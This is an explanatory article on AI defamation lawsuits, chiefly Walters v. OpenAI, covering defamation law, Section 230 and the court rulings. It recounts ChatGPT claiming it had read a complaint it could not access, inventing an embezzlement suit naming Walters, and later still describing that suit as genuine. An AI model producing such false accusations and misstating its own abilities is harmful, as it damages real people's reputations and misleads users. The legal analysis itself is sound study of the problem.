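# Ashley Belanger's coverage of AI defamation and hallucination lawsuits

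## Belanger's reporting and the law behind the lawsuits

Ashley Belanger is a senior policy reporter at Ars Technica, an American technology news site. Her subjects include people who say a chatbot invented damaging falsehoods about them. The best known is Mark Walters, a talk-radio host who sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2023 and lost in May 2025. Suits like his apply the old law of defamation to statements that no person wrote and nobody at the company had read.

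MIT lists Belanger in the class of 2020 of its science-writing program, with neuroscience and public health among her fields. She held a Knight Science Journalism fellowship in 2020–21. MIT's page gives her title as senior technology reporter and her beat as innovation. The titles differ, but AI lawsuits fit under either.

Ars Technica's reports on the subject include one on the filing of the Walters suit (June 2023), one on OpenAI's failed motion to dismiss it (January 2024) and one on a Norwegian father's complaint about ChatGPT (March 2025). This account of Belanger's articles relies on limited secondhand evidence. *Judge Refuses to Dismiss Libel Suit Against OpenAI*, by Frank Landymore of Futurism, summarizes the January 2024 report but credits Ars Technica without naming her. According to his summary, the report quoted Walters's lawyer, John Monroe, and described OpenAI's defenses, including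 that Walters was a public figure and that users were warned answers might be wrong. It also included Monroe's reply that a disclaimer does not stop a libelous statement from being libelous.

### How a model comes to accuse someone

The usual word for false output that a language model presents as fact is "hallucination". *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), a law review article, uses the word but cautions that it makes the software sound human, when the software has no purpose in what it produces. The distinction matters in court because liability for defamation depends a good deal on what the speaker knew.

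A language model learns patterns from a huge amount of text and uses them to predict what comes next, one word at a time. OpenAI (2023) described its models similarly in a July brief to a federal court in the Walters case. Prediction alone does not include checking claims against a record. The likeliest continuation is often true when the training text covers a question well. Otherwise, the model is likely to produce something that only sounds right, as Wang and Musser explain in *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?*, an article about a brief their New York University law clinic filed in the Walters case.

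Questions about wrongdoing are especially risky. A review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell gives the example of a user who asks for a named professor's criminal convictions, which assumes that there are some. In ordinary writing, a list of offenses tends to follow such a question, so the model may well supply one about a real person. False details arise the same way. In March 2023, Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar then at UCLA, asked ChatGPT about people in the news. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, it answered that one public figure had pleaded guilty to wire fraud and supported this with an invented Reuters quotation. News stories about guilty pleas usually contain quotations, so a good imitation of one does too.

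Letting the model search the web first does not remove the problem. In July 2026, Glyn Moody reported on Techdirt's *liability* page that a Munich court had issued a temporary injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had tied two publishers to scams. The court found that the software had confused the publishers with disreputable companies and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources.

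### What a plaintiff has to prove

US states make most of their own defamation law, within limits set by the First Amendment. Libel is written defamation and slander is spoken, so chatbot cases are nearly always about libel. A plaintiff must prove five things.

The first element of defamation is a false statement of fact about the plaintiff. Truth is a complete defense, but Browning (2026) points out in *Libel by Chatbot?* that a passage can be false even when its parts are true. Browning, a retired Texas appellate judge, distinguishes outright invention from what he calls libel by juxtaposition, where the output combines accurate facts about two people with similar names as if they were one person. He also lists misquotation and omission, such as an account of a prosecution that leaves out its dismissal.

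The plaintiff must next show publication, which in defamation law means only that the statement reached at least one person other than its subject. OpenAI disputes publication, even though it sounds easy to prove.

The next element is defamatory meaning, which requires that a reasonable reader take the words as stating damaging facts about the plaintiff. OpenAI (2023), in its November brief asking a Georgia state court to dismiss the Walters suit, argued that no reasonable user could read ChatGPT's output that way after so many warnings about errors. It added that the actual recipient must also have understood the words as defamatory, and that the journalist who received this output did not believe it. Browning responds to the first point that newspapers are liable for libel even though everyone knows they make mistakes. Wang and Musser add that OpenAI markets ChatGPT as reliable. These are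 good replies to a general warning at the bottom of a screen, but they have less force where the software has just told the user that it cannot open the document he wants summarized.

The fourth element is fault, and what a plaintiff must prove depends largely on their standing in public life. A private person generally has to prove negligence. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a law firm's note on the judgment, calls this the baseline and defines the standard as what a reasonable publisher with the profession's typical skill and experience would have done. Browning gives the example of the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette*, which reported the indictment of a lawyer named Eugene Fitzhugh but printed a photograph of a different lawyer, J. Michael Fitzhugh. The second Fitzhugh sued, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a verdict for him based on the paper's negligence.

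A public figure suing for defamation has to prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, the standard has nothing to do with spite. The Supreme Court set the rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, and the plaintiff must meet it with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard of proof than most civil cases require. Some people are public figures for all purposes because of their general fame, while others are public figures only for a particular controversy that they have joined or been drawn into.

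Neither standard fits language models well. OpenAI told the Georgia court that actual malice depends on the defendant's state of mind about the specific statement, and that a model cannot know or doubt anything about a particular output. If courts treat that argument as decisive, a public figure could hardly ever win. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may instead ask whether a company was reckless in designing or deploying a model likely to produce falsehoods, or in failing to correct them after being notified.

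Wang and Musser see problems at both extremes. If a company escapes fault because no human can watch outputs as they appear, a person whom the model repeatedly and falsely accuses has no remedy, even when the company knows about it. But nobody could safely offer a chatbot if knowing that models sometimes hallucinate were enough for negligence, as Walters contended, because every developer knows that. Wang and Musser's clinic proposed a test closer to product law, based on whether the developer could have chosen a different design that reduced the risk without spoiling the product, and whether it monitored the outputs properly after release. This seems the most workable of the proposals, though a plaintiff would have to prove engineering facts that only the company is likely to know.

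The last element is damages, the harm that the statement did. Walters asked for compensatory damages, which compensate for a loss, and punitive damages, which punish the defendant. OpenAI argued that the statement had not harmed his reputation because nobody believed it. An accusation seen by one skeptical reader is a weak basis for a large claim, even if the other elements are strong.

### Section 230 and text that a model composes

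Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 usually gives a website a threshold defense when it is sued over words on its pages. The law forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. In *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, Brown (2026) gives the standard example that if she defames someone on Facebook, she is responsible and Meta is not.

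Whether Section 230 protects AI companies from liability for chatbot output depends on the word "another" in the phrase "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Browning argues that an AI company meets this definition when its model writes an accusation that appears in none of the text it drew on. Courts already deny immunity to services that materially contribute to what makes content unlawful, and composing the libel is clearly a material contribution. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, took the same view of ChatGPT in 2023. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much during a Supreme Court argument, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*.

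By contrast, an essay in the James Madison Institute's *The Journal, Fall 2025* (2025) argues that models "remixing and predicting speech" would probably count as computer services rather than content providers. This is plausible when a chatbot repeats a libel that somebody else posted, but much less plausible for hallucinations, because nobody had made the accusation before.

Brown raises the possibility that the chatbot itself is the "other" provider, which would leave the company immune, and quotes Volokh's objection that the libeled person would then have no recourse "against anyone". The user's role is a harder problem, because someone who works around a model's safeguards to extract a libel has arguably helped to write it. Brown cites the law professor Eric Goldman's suggestion that courts may end up treating user and model as co-creators, which has no clear precedent. For that reason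 she opposes the blanket exclusion of generative AI from Section 230 that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2023.

No American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's defamatory answer. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's alert from August, still called the law's application to such AI products "an issue of first impression", meaning no court has settled it. The nearest ruling concerns advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors sued over fraudulent stock ads on Facebook and Instagram, alleging that Meta's own AI tool had written some of the false text at the scammers' prompting. In March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, writing that the scammers had supplied the inspiration "but that language is still the creation of Meta". The same day, he dismissed a companion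 case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads.

*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, offers one reading of the pair, that anything new a model writes falls outside Section 230. *Bouck* calls for some caution because it was a trial court's ruling on unproven allegations and did not concern defamation. In June the same judge also dismissed the case because federal securities law displaced the plaintiffs' state-law claims.

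The defenses companies choose are also suggestive. In its November 2023 brief, OpenAI challenged the Walters suit on publication, meaning, malice and jurisdiction, but did not invoke Section 230. An expert who spoke to Fortune (2025) noted that Character.AI, another chatbot company, had also not invoked it in a different kind of suit, and took this as close to recognizing that the defense would fail. That may read too much into the omission, since lawyers leave out arguments for many reasons and one company's choice doesn't bind others.

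### Whether an answer to one user is a publication

If Section 230 does not apply, the plaintiff must still prove the elements of defamation. OpenAI's most surprising argument concerns the second element, publication, and whether a company "publishes" something by showing it to a single customer in a private chat.

Volokh thinks an AI's answer to a single user can plainly count as publication. In *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*, a post on his law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he notes that the word is a legal term of art. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law that judges often follow, requires only that the defendant communicate the statement, intentionally or negligently, to someone other than the person it defames. A personal letter or a telephone call qualifies. Libel doesn't require a wide audience, though some other claims do, such as false light,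 a privacy claim over misleading portrayals. Volokh thinks many separate answers to many users could meet even that requirement, since a web page also reaches its readers one at a time.

OpenAI's November brief instead describes ChatGPT as a drafting tool. It points to terms of use that give the user ownership of the output, call it draft language and make the user responsible for checking it before publishing. The brief argues that the text therefore went only to its own "owner and author", and that no third party received it. It compares this to spellcheck in a word processor.

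OpenAI relied on a Georgia rule that a statement is not published if it is passed within an organization to someone whose duties give them reason to receive it. It also cited *Murray v. ILG Technologies*, a 2020 federal appeals decision. Applicants to the Georgia Bar had sued a software maker, saying its product wrongly reported that they had failed the exam. According to OpenAI, the court held that the software's reports to the Bar either were not publications or fell under the exception for internal communications.

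Volokh has the better argument. The sender of a letter has published what it says, even though the recipient owns the letter. Spellcheck corrects words the writer has already chosen, but the journalist in the Walters case asked about a lawsuit and received an embezzlement accusation he had not supplied. *Murray* is a closer comparison because that software also produced a false result about real people. But the Bar was using it to process its own exam, and it is hard to describe a member of the public with a ChatGPT account as part of OpenAI's organization.

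Walters's lawyers replied that under Georgia law a libel is published once it reaches anyone besides its target, as it did when it reached the journalist. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reprints their reply. The judge let the suit proceed in January 2024 without giving reasons, so it is unclear from her order what she thought of the spellcheck comparison.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh writes that perhaps the strongest case for the companies' immunity is that a chatbot's answer gives users a valuable, if tentative, first attempt at their research. That is a reason to protect the answer even though the company has published it.

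## How the Walters suit began and survived its first test

The Walters case began with a request to summarize a real lawsuit. On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights nonprofit, sued Washington state attorney general Robert Ferguson over his office's investigation of the foundation. Fred Riehl, who edited the gun-rights news site AmmoLand and sat on the foundation's board, received a press release about the suit the same day, with a link to the complaint. He had been friends with Mark Walters for more than a decade.

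### The exchange with ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), which draws on the chat logs, gives the fullest account of what Riehl did next. He first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT and asked for a summary, which was accurate. He then closed that conversation, opened another and pasted in only the complaint's web address, though his version of ChatGPT could not open web pages. It first replied that it could not read documents and that he should consult a lawyer.

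Riehl entered the address again with no other text. This time ChatGPT apologized, said it had reviewed the document, and described a suit over embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of the foundation. It did not mention the attorney general. Riehl asked whether ChatGPT could read the document and gave the address a third time. ChatGPT said it could, and named Mark Walters as the embezzler.

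Riehl asked ChatGPT for the paragraph about Walters, and it wrote that Walters had been treasurer since at least 2012 and had falsified bank statements to hide his thefts. Riehl then asked for the whole complaint, and Walters attached the result to his own *Complaint* (2023). In the fabricated suit, filed in a Seattle federal court, the foundation's founder, Alan Gottlieb, accuses Walters of fraud and of spending the foundation's money on vacations, gifts and clothing, with supposed losses of more than $5 million. Its case number is 2:23-cv-00555, while the real suit against Ferguson was 2:23-cv-00647. The text broke off partway through the list of remedies, and when Riehl asked ChatGPT to complete the section, it added a demand for punitive damages.

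At a glance this is a convincing legal document, but it oddly gives Walters's residence in Georgia as a reason for a court in Washington state to hear the case. Walters does live in Georgia and Gottlieb does run the foundation, so a reader who checked only those facts would have found them correct.

ChatGPT probably made the error because it had the complaint's text in the first conversation but only its web address in the second. The address contained the foundation's initials and the word "Complaint", which was enough to predict a plausible lawsuit but not the real one. It is less clear why ChatGPT named Walters. Techdirt's *OpenAI Sued For Defamation Over ChatGPT 'Hallucination'*, an early and skeptical commentary, could offer no explanation. Walters had often written about gun rights, so his name may well have appeared near the foundation's in the training text.

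Riehl kept investigating for more than two hours. He asked ChatGPT about news reports and other files in the same web folder, and he looked up the case number, which belonged to an unrelated case. He also called Gottlieb, who told him that none of it had happened. When Riehl asked ChatGPT why its reply had nothing to do with the document he had sent, it still described a complaint against Walters as genuine. Riehl replied that this was completely false. He never published the accusation. The next day he and Walters each tried the same prompts again, and ChatGPT made up other lawsuits that did not involve Walters, as OpenAI told the federal court that July.

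### The complaint and the detour through federal court

Walters sued on June 5, 2023, in the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia. Browning puts the filing in July, but the clerk's stamp and one of Browning's own footnotes give the June date. He also dates the exchange to May 4, as Walters first did. The logs show May 3, the date Walters later used in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

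The complaint is five pages long without its attachments. Walters alleged that OpenAI had published the accusation by sending it to Riehl, that it had been negligent, and that it either knew the accusation was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He called the output libel per se, a category for accusations, such as a charge of crime, that are so damaging that the plaintiff need not prove a specific loss. Riehl signed a declaration under penalty of perjury that the account of his conversation was true. That account goes straight from his request to the accusation, leaving out the accurate first summary, the refusal and the repeated prompting, which later became the core of OpenAI's defense.

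Sources disagree about how close Walters was to the foundation. In the complaint he denied any "employment or official relationship" with it, and Browning writes that he never served it in any capacity, but Landymore describes him as associated with it. OpenAI later told the court that he had a "semi-official role" as a spokesperson, citing his own website and testimony from Gottlieb and Riehl. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, gives the role as East Coast media spokesperson. By 2025 Walters was claiming only that he had "no direct affiliation". The filings are consistent if he spoke for the foundation without being employed by it, in which case his original denial was too broad and Browning's version is wrong. Both sides agree that he never held either financial post, so a spokesperson role doesn't make the accusation any truer, but it does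 help OpenAI's argument that he was a public figure in the field the accusation concerned.

OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July. Federal courts can hear a state-law claim if the two sides are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. A limited liability company like OpenAI, L.L.C. is a citizen of every state where its owners are citizens. If an owner is also a limited liability company, the court has to look at that company's owners too, and so on, as Volokh explains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Model" Lawsuit Against OpenAI Headed Back to Georgia Court*. OpenAI listed the states where its indirect owners were citizens but did not name the owners. Judge Michael Brown ordered it to name them by October 6, and OpenAI gave up on federal court instead. Brown sent the case back to state court on October 25, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Defamation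 Suit Gets Sent Back to Georgia State Court* (2023). Walters then asked for $8,400 in legal fees for the move to federal court. The court refused without explanation, and a federal appeals court returned the question because it could not review the decision without reasons, as The Volokh Conspiracy later reported.

Losing access to federal court probably hurt OpenAI. Since the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*, plaintiffs in federal court have had to allege facts that make their claims plausible. OpenAI cited *Iqbal* in July and argued that Walters had not adequately pleaded actual malice. Georgia's courts require much less at the pleading stage.

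While the case was still in federal court, Walters had strengthened his allegations about fault. In his *Amended Complaint* (2023), filed on September 8, he pointed out that the foundation lists its officers and posts its audited accounts online, so OpenAI could easily have learned that he was never treasurer. He cited press reports about hallucinations and a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". He also alleged that when Riehl questioned the accusation, OpenAI "insisted" it was accurate. No employee had done so, and the allegation works only if ChatGPT's output counts as the company's own statement, which was much of what the two sides disputed.

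### OpenAI's arguments and Walters's replies

Back in Gwinnett County, OpenAI filed its third motion to dismiss on November 1, supported by its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2023). Walters answered on November 30 in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Third Motion to Dismiss* (2023).

OpenAI first argued that Riehl, the only reader, had not believed the accusation, citing his message telling ChatGPT that the answer was false. Walters replied that Riehl had questioned the accusation, which is different from disbelieving it. OpenAI wanted users to check ChatGPT's answers, and Riehl had done so by calling Gottlieb. The timing partly supports this reply. By OpenAI's own later account, Riehl challenged the answer after speaking to Gottlieb, so the challenge proves little about what he had thought two hours before. His testimony on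 that point came later and favored OpenAI.

OpenAI argued that no reasonable user could have taken the output as fact. It pointed to a warning at login, another under the text box, and terms of use that warned against relying solely on the models for legal advice. ChatGPT had also told Riehl more than once that it could not access the files he wanted. Walters compared the company to a gossip who starts every wild accusation with "Now this may not be true, but".

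The specific refusals are better evidence for OpenAI than the general warnings, but they are less consistent than OpenAI suggests in its brief. One refusal included the statement that ChatGPT could "access and analyze the text content of files that are publicly accessible", and the foundation's complaint was such a file. OpenAI quoted that statement in its account of the facts but left it out when quoting the same reply in its argument. A user who had read the whole conversation would have seen a denial that ChatGPT could read the document, then a claim that it had, and then what looked like the document's full text.

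The two sides also disputed publication, on the grounds already described.

On fault, OpenAI argued that Walters was a public figure because he had three books and a show on more than 200 radio stations, and that he therefore had to prove actual malice. Walters responded that public-figure status depends partly on facts and that OpenAI had not identified a particular controversy he had joined. That response was a little unfair, because OpenAI had pointed to his gun-rights advocacy and his involvement with the foundation. But a field of activism is broader than a controversy, and the public had not been debating the alleged embezzlement before ChatGPT invented it.

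On malice, OpenAI argued that nobody at the company knew of this particular statement. Walters relied on what the company knew in general, including Altman's remark. Techdirt had already rejected that reasoning in June, arguing that knowing a system sometimes makes things up is different from knowing that it has done so in a given case. Malice was the weakest part of Walters's reply because, although he could allege recklessness, his supporting facts concerned ChatGPT as a whole.

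Finally, OpenAI argued that a Georgia court had no jurisdiction over a Delaware company based in California. Walters could easily answer this because OpenAI had registered to do business in Georgia, and the state's supreme court held in 2021 that registration is enough. OpenAI acknowledged the ruling but suggested that a more recent US Supreme Court decision had put it in doubt, and said it was raising the argument to preserve it.

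Walters's most important reply, which applied to nearly all of these arguments, was that Georgia is a "notice pleading" state, where a complaint need only tell the defendant what the claim is about. A judge may dismiss it only if the plaintiff could not win under any facts he might prove within its terms. The judge reads the complaint in the plaintiff's favor, and the defendant must wait until summary judgment to argue its own version of the facts. OpenAI's best material, the parts of the transcript that Walters had left out, was its own version of the facts. It had attached the chat logs to its answer and cited Georgia cases that let a judge consider such exhibits. But even if the judge agreed to read the logs, they would justify dismissal only if they ruled out every version of events in which Walters could win.

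### What the denial decided

Judge Tracie Cason heard the lawyers on December 6 and denied the motion on January 11, 2024. In her one-page *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2024), she wrote that she had considered the arguments and reviewed the file and the law, but she gave no reasons for her decision. Volokh notes on The Volokh Conspiracy that state courts commonly give no reasons, and presumes that she agreed with much of what Walters had argued.

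That is a fair guess, but it doesn't explain which part she agreed with. Any of OpenAI's arguments, if accepted, would have ended the case or removed it from her court, so she must have found all of them insufficient at that stage. She may have thought some were wrong in law, or that it was too early to tell. The pleading rule alone could explain her decision on every argument except jurisdiction, which the 2021 precedent could explain. The order allowed the two sides to start collecting evidence, but it did not settle whether Walters was a public figure, whether warnings can protect a chatbot's maker, or whether anyone had libeled him.

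Matthew Kohel, a lawyer at Saul Ewing, similarly warned in AI Business' *ChatGPT Sued for Libel* against using the ruling to predict the outcome, because a motion to dismiss tests the plaintiff's allegations, not the evidence. He also suggested that Walters might have to show that someone at OpenAI had put the false information into the training data with intent to defame him, but reckless disregard for the truth would be enough to prove actual malice. Still, his forecast of "an uphill battle" was sound, and Walters lost in May 2025.

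### What the Ars Technica report added

Much of the coverage in January 2024 drew on the same court papers, but Ars Technica also had a comment from Walters's lawyer, John Monroe. According to Landymore, who quotes the comment, Monroe was pleased that the parties would be able to explore the merits of the case and "obtain a decision" on them. The comment is restrained for a winning lawyer and describes the ruling accurately.

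The other addition was Monroe's line that a disclaimer does not make a libelous statement "non-libelous", which AI Business reports he gave directly to Ars Technica. In his November brief, he made the same point with the gossip comparison instead. The new line is clearer, but it assumes part of what Walters had to prove, since OpenAI argued that the warnings and refusals together kept the statement from being libelous in the first place.

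Landymore's summary focuses on disclaimers and on whether Walters was a public figure, and he suggests that these arguments might help explain Judge Cason's ruling. Both were important to the case, but this explanation is speculative because Cason mentioned neither in her order. Landymore also writes that OpenAI argued ChatGPT "is not a publication", which could lead readers to think the dispute was about whether ChatGPT resembles a newspaper, when it was about whether the words had reached a third party.

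Landymore's summary does not mention Georgia's pleading rule, the most likely explanation for the result. MediaPost's *OpenAI Must Face Libel Suit Over Chatbot Fabrication, Judge Rules* gives the rule proper weight, reporting Monroe's argument that OpenAI's objections were premature and depended on facts that only an exchange of evidence could settle. Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* also reports that Walters relied on the state's pleading standards. The ruling let Monroe make his argument about disclaimers again with evidence, and the court later sided with OpenAI on the warnings. A reader who had only Landymore's version could easily conclude that Monroe had already won that argument.

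## Why the court ruled for OpenAI in 2025

On May 19, 2025, Judge Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, ending the case without a trial. Cason had let the suit go forward in January 2024, when Walters could still rely on what he might later prove. By 2025 the two sides had finished discovery, in which they exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. OpenAI now only had to point to an element of libel for which Walters had no evidence, and he had to answer with specific evidence that a jury could accept. Cason still had to view the facts in the light most favorable to Walters.

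Lawyers had questioned Walters, Riehl and Gottlieb, and OpenAI had added a report by Christopher White, an expert on language models. Cason unsealed parts of this record in April 2025 at the request of the New York University law clinic. Neither side objected, according to the Superior Court of Gwinnett County's *Walters Unsealing Order* (2025).

### Whether the output stated a fact

Cason first held that the output had no defamatory meaning. Georgia's test, as Loeb & Loeb quote it, is whether readers could have "reasonably understood" the words as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Cason applied the test to a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position", which was unusual.

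OpenAI had given Riehl three general warnings. In its terms of use, it cautioned that output might not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts" and told users to check it. Riehl accepted those terms when he opened his account in January 2023 and again when he bought a subscription on the day of the exchange. A notice at login warned of "incorrect or misleading information", and a line under the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts."

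Riehl also had reasons to doubt this particular answer. The version he used, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet connection and little information about events after 2021, but the foundation had filed its lawsuit that same day. ChatGPT had replied that it could not open the link, and later that its knowledge stopped in September 2021. Cason treated both replies as warnings. The second is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the chat log it came after the accusation, when Riehl asked for news reports about the case. Walters argued that OpenAI had not shown that Riehl knew of any cutoff.

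Finally, Riehl knew both ChatGPT and the foundation well. He had used ChatGPT for months, partly to draft articles, and had seen it give "flat-out fictional" responses. He had the real complaint and a press release about it, and as a board member he knew that Walters had never run the foundation's finances. According to Eric Goldman's blog, Riehl knew within about 90 minutes that ChatGPT had made up the accusation.

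It is less clear what Riehl believed during those 90 minutes. OpenAI quoted his testimony that he knew at once the answer was "not accurate". Walters quoted Riehl's statements in the same deposition that the output was "very convincing" and that "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Riehl had consulted his business partner, who agreed that the accusation could be true and suggested calling Gottlieb. Riehl testified that he did not know the accusation was false until he made that call.

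Both sets of quotations can be accurate. Riehl knew that ChatGPT was not describing the suit against the attorney general, but he suspected for a time that it had found a different suit, against Walters, in files closed to the public. OpenAI acknowledged this testimony in a footnote and replied that no reasonable user could have read the output that way. The reply is awkward because Riehl, an experienced user who had the real complaint, had read it that way.

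The ruling is weakest where Cason wrote that a reasonable user would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". A person who checks an accusation has normally understood it as one. The Georgia test concerns whether a sentence asserts a fact, not whether the reader accepts it, so Walters had enough to ask for a jury.

OpenAI did better under a separate Georgia rule, by which a statement is not defamatory if its recipients did not take it as factual. Riehl eventually disbelieved the accusation, and Browning quotes Cason as relying on what Riehl concluded "after time for reflection". The rule helps OpenAI only if a court considers the reader's final view and ignores an hour or more of earlier suspicion.

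### Whether a warning is enough

Volokh argued in 2023, in Reason's *Large Libel Models*, that a company's notice of possible errors does not rule out libel liability. In his main example, a newspaper accuses a named man of child molestation, and a front-page warning that it may sometimes publish inaccurate information does not protect it. Volokh would treat a label of fiction or parody differently, because a reader of fiction has no reason to take the text as a factual claim. OpenAI's warnings are much closer to the newspaper's, because a notice that some information may be wrong implies that the rest is right.

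Browning makes the same comparison with newspapers, and adds that AI companies readily advertise their models' scores on the bar exam. He also objects that OpenAI relied too heavily on what Riehl privately knew, since a reasonable reader without that knowledge might have believed the accusation.

Musser, Wang and Karr (2024) took up Volokh's example in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, a brief from the New York University clinic supporting neither side. They argued that a disclaimer is one part of the context and cannot settle the matter alone. They cited *Harcrow v. Struhar*, a 1999 Georgia decision in which a speaker said he was "not saying" the plaintiffs had committed an atrocious act, but this did not cancel the plain meaning of the accusation. Under *Smith v. Stewart* (2008), another Georgia precedent that favored Walters, even the label "fiction" does not protect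 a passage that readers could reasonably take as describing a real person.

OpenAI cited decisions from other states and federal courts in which claims had failed because of cautious wording. In most of those cases, the statement itself contained a hedge, such as "we believe" or "we do not know". ChatGPT's account of the embezzlement contained no such hedge.

The newspaper comparison leaves out ChatGPT's refusal. A closer comparison would be a reporter who admits he has not read a court file and then describes it in detail. Listeners should be suspicious, but their suspicion might fade if he then insisted that he had read it after all. ChatGPT contradicted its refusal in much the same way, and Musser and colleagues thought a reasonable reader could therefore have taken the accusation as fact.

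Goldman calls the lawsuit "terrible" but notes that if disclaimers like OpenAI's are sufficient, "this litigation genre is moot", since any company can add one. He also offers a narrower reading, in which a statement is less likely to be defamatory when the person asking knows that chatbots hallucinate. The narrower reading fits the case better because Cason relied on the general warnings together with the refusal, the cutoff and Riehl's experience, so she did not have to decide whether a disclaimer alone is enough.

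Clay Calvert, a legal commentator, defends the ruling in *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. He argues that it encourages AI companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to verify chatbot output. He thinks that if a newspaper prints a chatbot's libel, the victim should have a better chance of winning a suit against the newspaper than against the chatbot's maker.

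That argument is persuasive for journalists, whose job includes checking. It is less persuasive for an employer or landlord who acts on a false accusation without publishing anything, because the victim has no newspaper to sue and never saw the warning. Calvert's two incentives for companies also conflict, because a company that can defeat every claim with a warning has less legal reason to reduce errors. Cason's reasoning about fault supports Calvert's position better, since it depended on what OpenAI had done to prevent mistakes.

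### The missing standard of care

In Georgia libel cases, the customs of the defendant's profession largely set the standard for negligence, and a plaintiff normally proves those customs through an expert. Walters had no expert, and Cason found that he had identified no evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher would have used or of any failure by OpenAI to use them.

Walters hardly addressed the problem in his brief. He wrote that OpenAI "has not argued that it was not at least negligent" and that negligence was in any case a question for the jury. But OpenAI had argued under a separate heading that it was not negligent, citing White's report. White wrote that OpenAI trained its models on enormous amounts of data and then adjusted them using human feedback, partly to reduce hallucinations. He added that every major model still made such errors and that no company could check the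 accuracy of answers as a model produced them.

Walters's remaining argument was that OpenAI had been negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would sometimes invent things. Cason replied that Walters had identified no case that made a publisher negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". His rule would make a developer liable for any mistaken output, "no matter the care it took". The Supreme Court's 1974 decision in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* forbids states to impose strict liability, which is liability without regard to fault, for defamation.

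Cason was right about this. Musser and colleagues, who opposed OpenAI on disclaimers, had reached the same conclusion five months earlier. Their own test required a feasible safer design or a specific failure of monitoring, and they also doubted that the record contained either.

ChatGPT refused to describe the document the first time Riehl gave it the link but invented its contents the second time. An expert could have examined whether OpenAI could have made it refuse both times. Error rates also differed between models. The clinic's brief cites a study by William Walters and Esther Wilder that found fabricated references in 55% of GPT-3.5's outputs and 18% of GPT-4's. OpenAI had already announced GPT-4 when Riehl used the older model. None of this proves negligence, because the study measured false references rather than false accusations, and a better model may cost more to run. But expert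 testimony on this kind of evidence could have taken the question of negligence to a jury.

Even with an expert, a plaintiff may struggle to show that a company fell short of the industry's customs. Goldman notes that OpenAI is large enough to set those customs, so it will probably always meet them, while smaller companies may not. Comparing a company with its competitors is also of little use if all of them are careless. The clinic's test partly avoids this problem because it depends on what a developer could feasibly have done, although industry practice is still important evidence under it.

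### Walters as a public figure

Walters would have lost under Cason's negligence ruling even if he had been a private person. She also held that he was a public figure, citing his prominence as a commentator and his admission that 1.2 million people listened to each 15-minute segment of his program. According to Goldman, she classed him as a public figure only for a particular controversy with respect to the alleged embezzlement.

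The relevant controversy was difficult to identify. OpenAI defined it as the advocacy of gun-rights organizations, and noted that Walters had called the foundation's real lawsuit a "huge story" on his show. OpenAI also relied on a Georgia decision about Richard Jewell, the security guard the press named as a suspect in the 1996 Atlanta Olympics bombing. Jewell had given interviews about the bombing, and the court in his case defined the controversy broadly and asked only whether the statements related to it.

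Walters answered that a controversy must exist before the statement is made, and that ChatGPT had invented this one. He contrasted his case with *Silvester v. American Broadcasting Companies*, which OpenAI had cited, where people were already discussing corruption in the sport of jai alai before ABC broadcast its accusations. He argued that calling the subject gun rights was like calling the Enron fraud a controversy about energy. This is a strong argument, but he also denied that there was any public controversy about corruption in gun-rights groups generally, while acknowledging in a footnote to the same passage that the National Rifle Association had been accused of mismanaging its funds. Cason's classification is defensible on that broader view of the controversy, though another judge could reasonably have disagreed.

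As a public figure, Walters had to prove actual malice. Calvert quotes Cason's finding that there was "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this output would probably be false. OpenAI's general knowledge that ChatGPT hallucinates was not enough, because Cason required awareness about the specific output. Cason also relied on White's testimony, which Walters had not tried to rebut, that OpenAI had "gone to great lengths" to reduce hallucinations.

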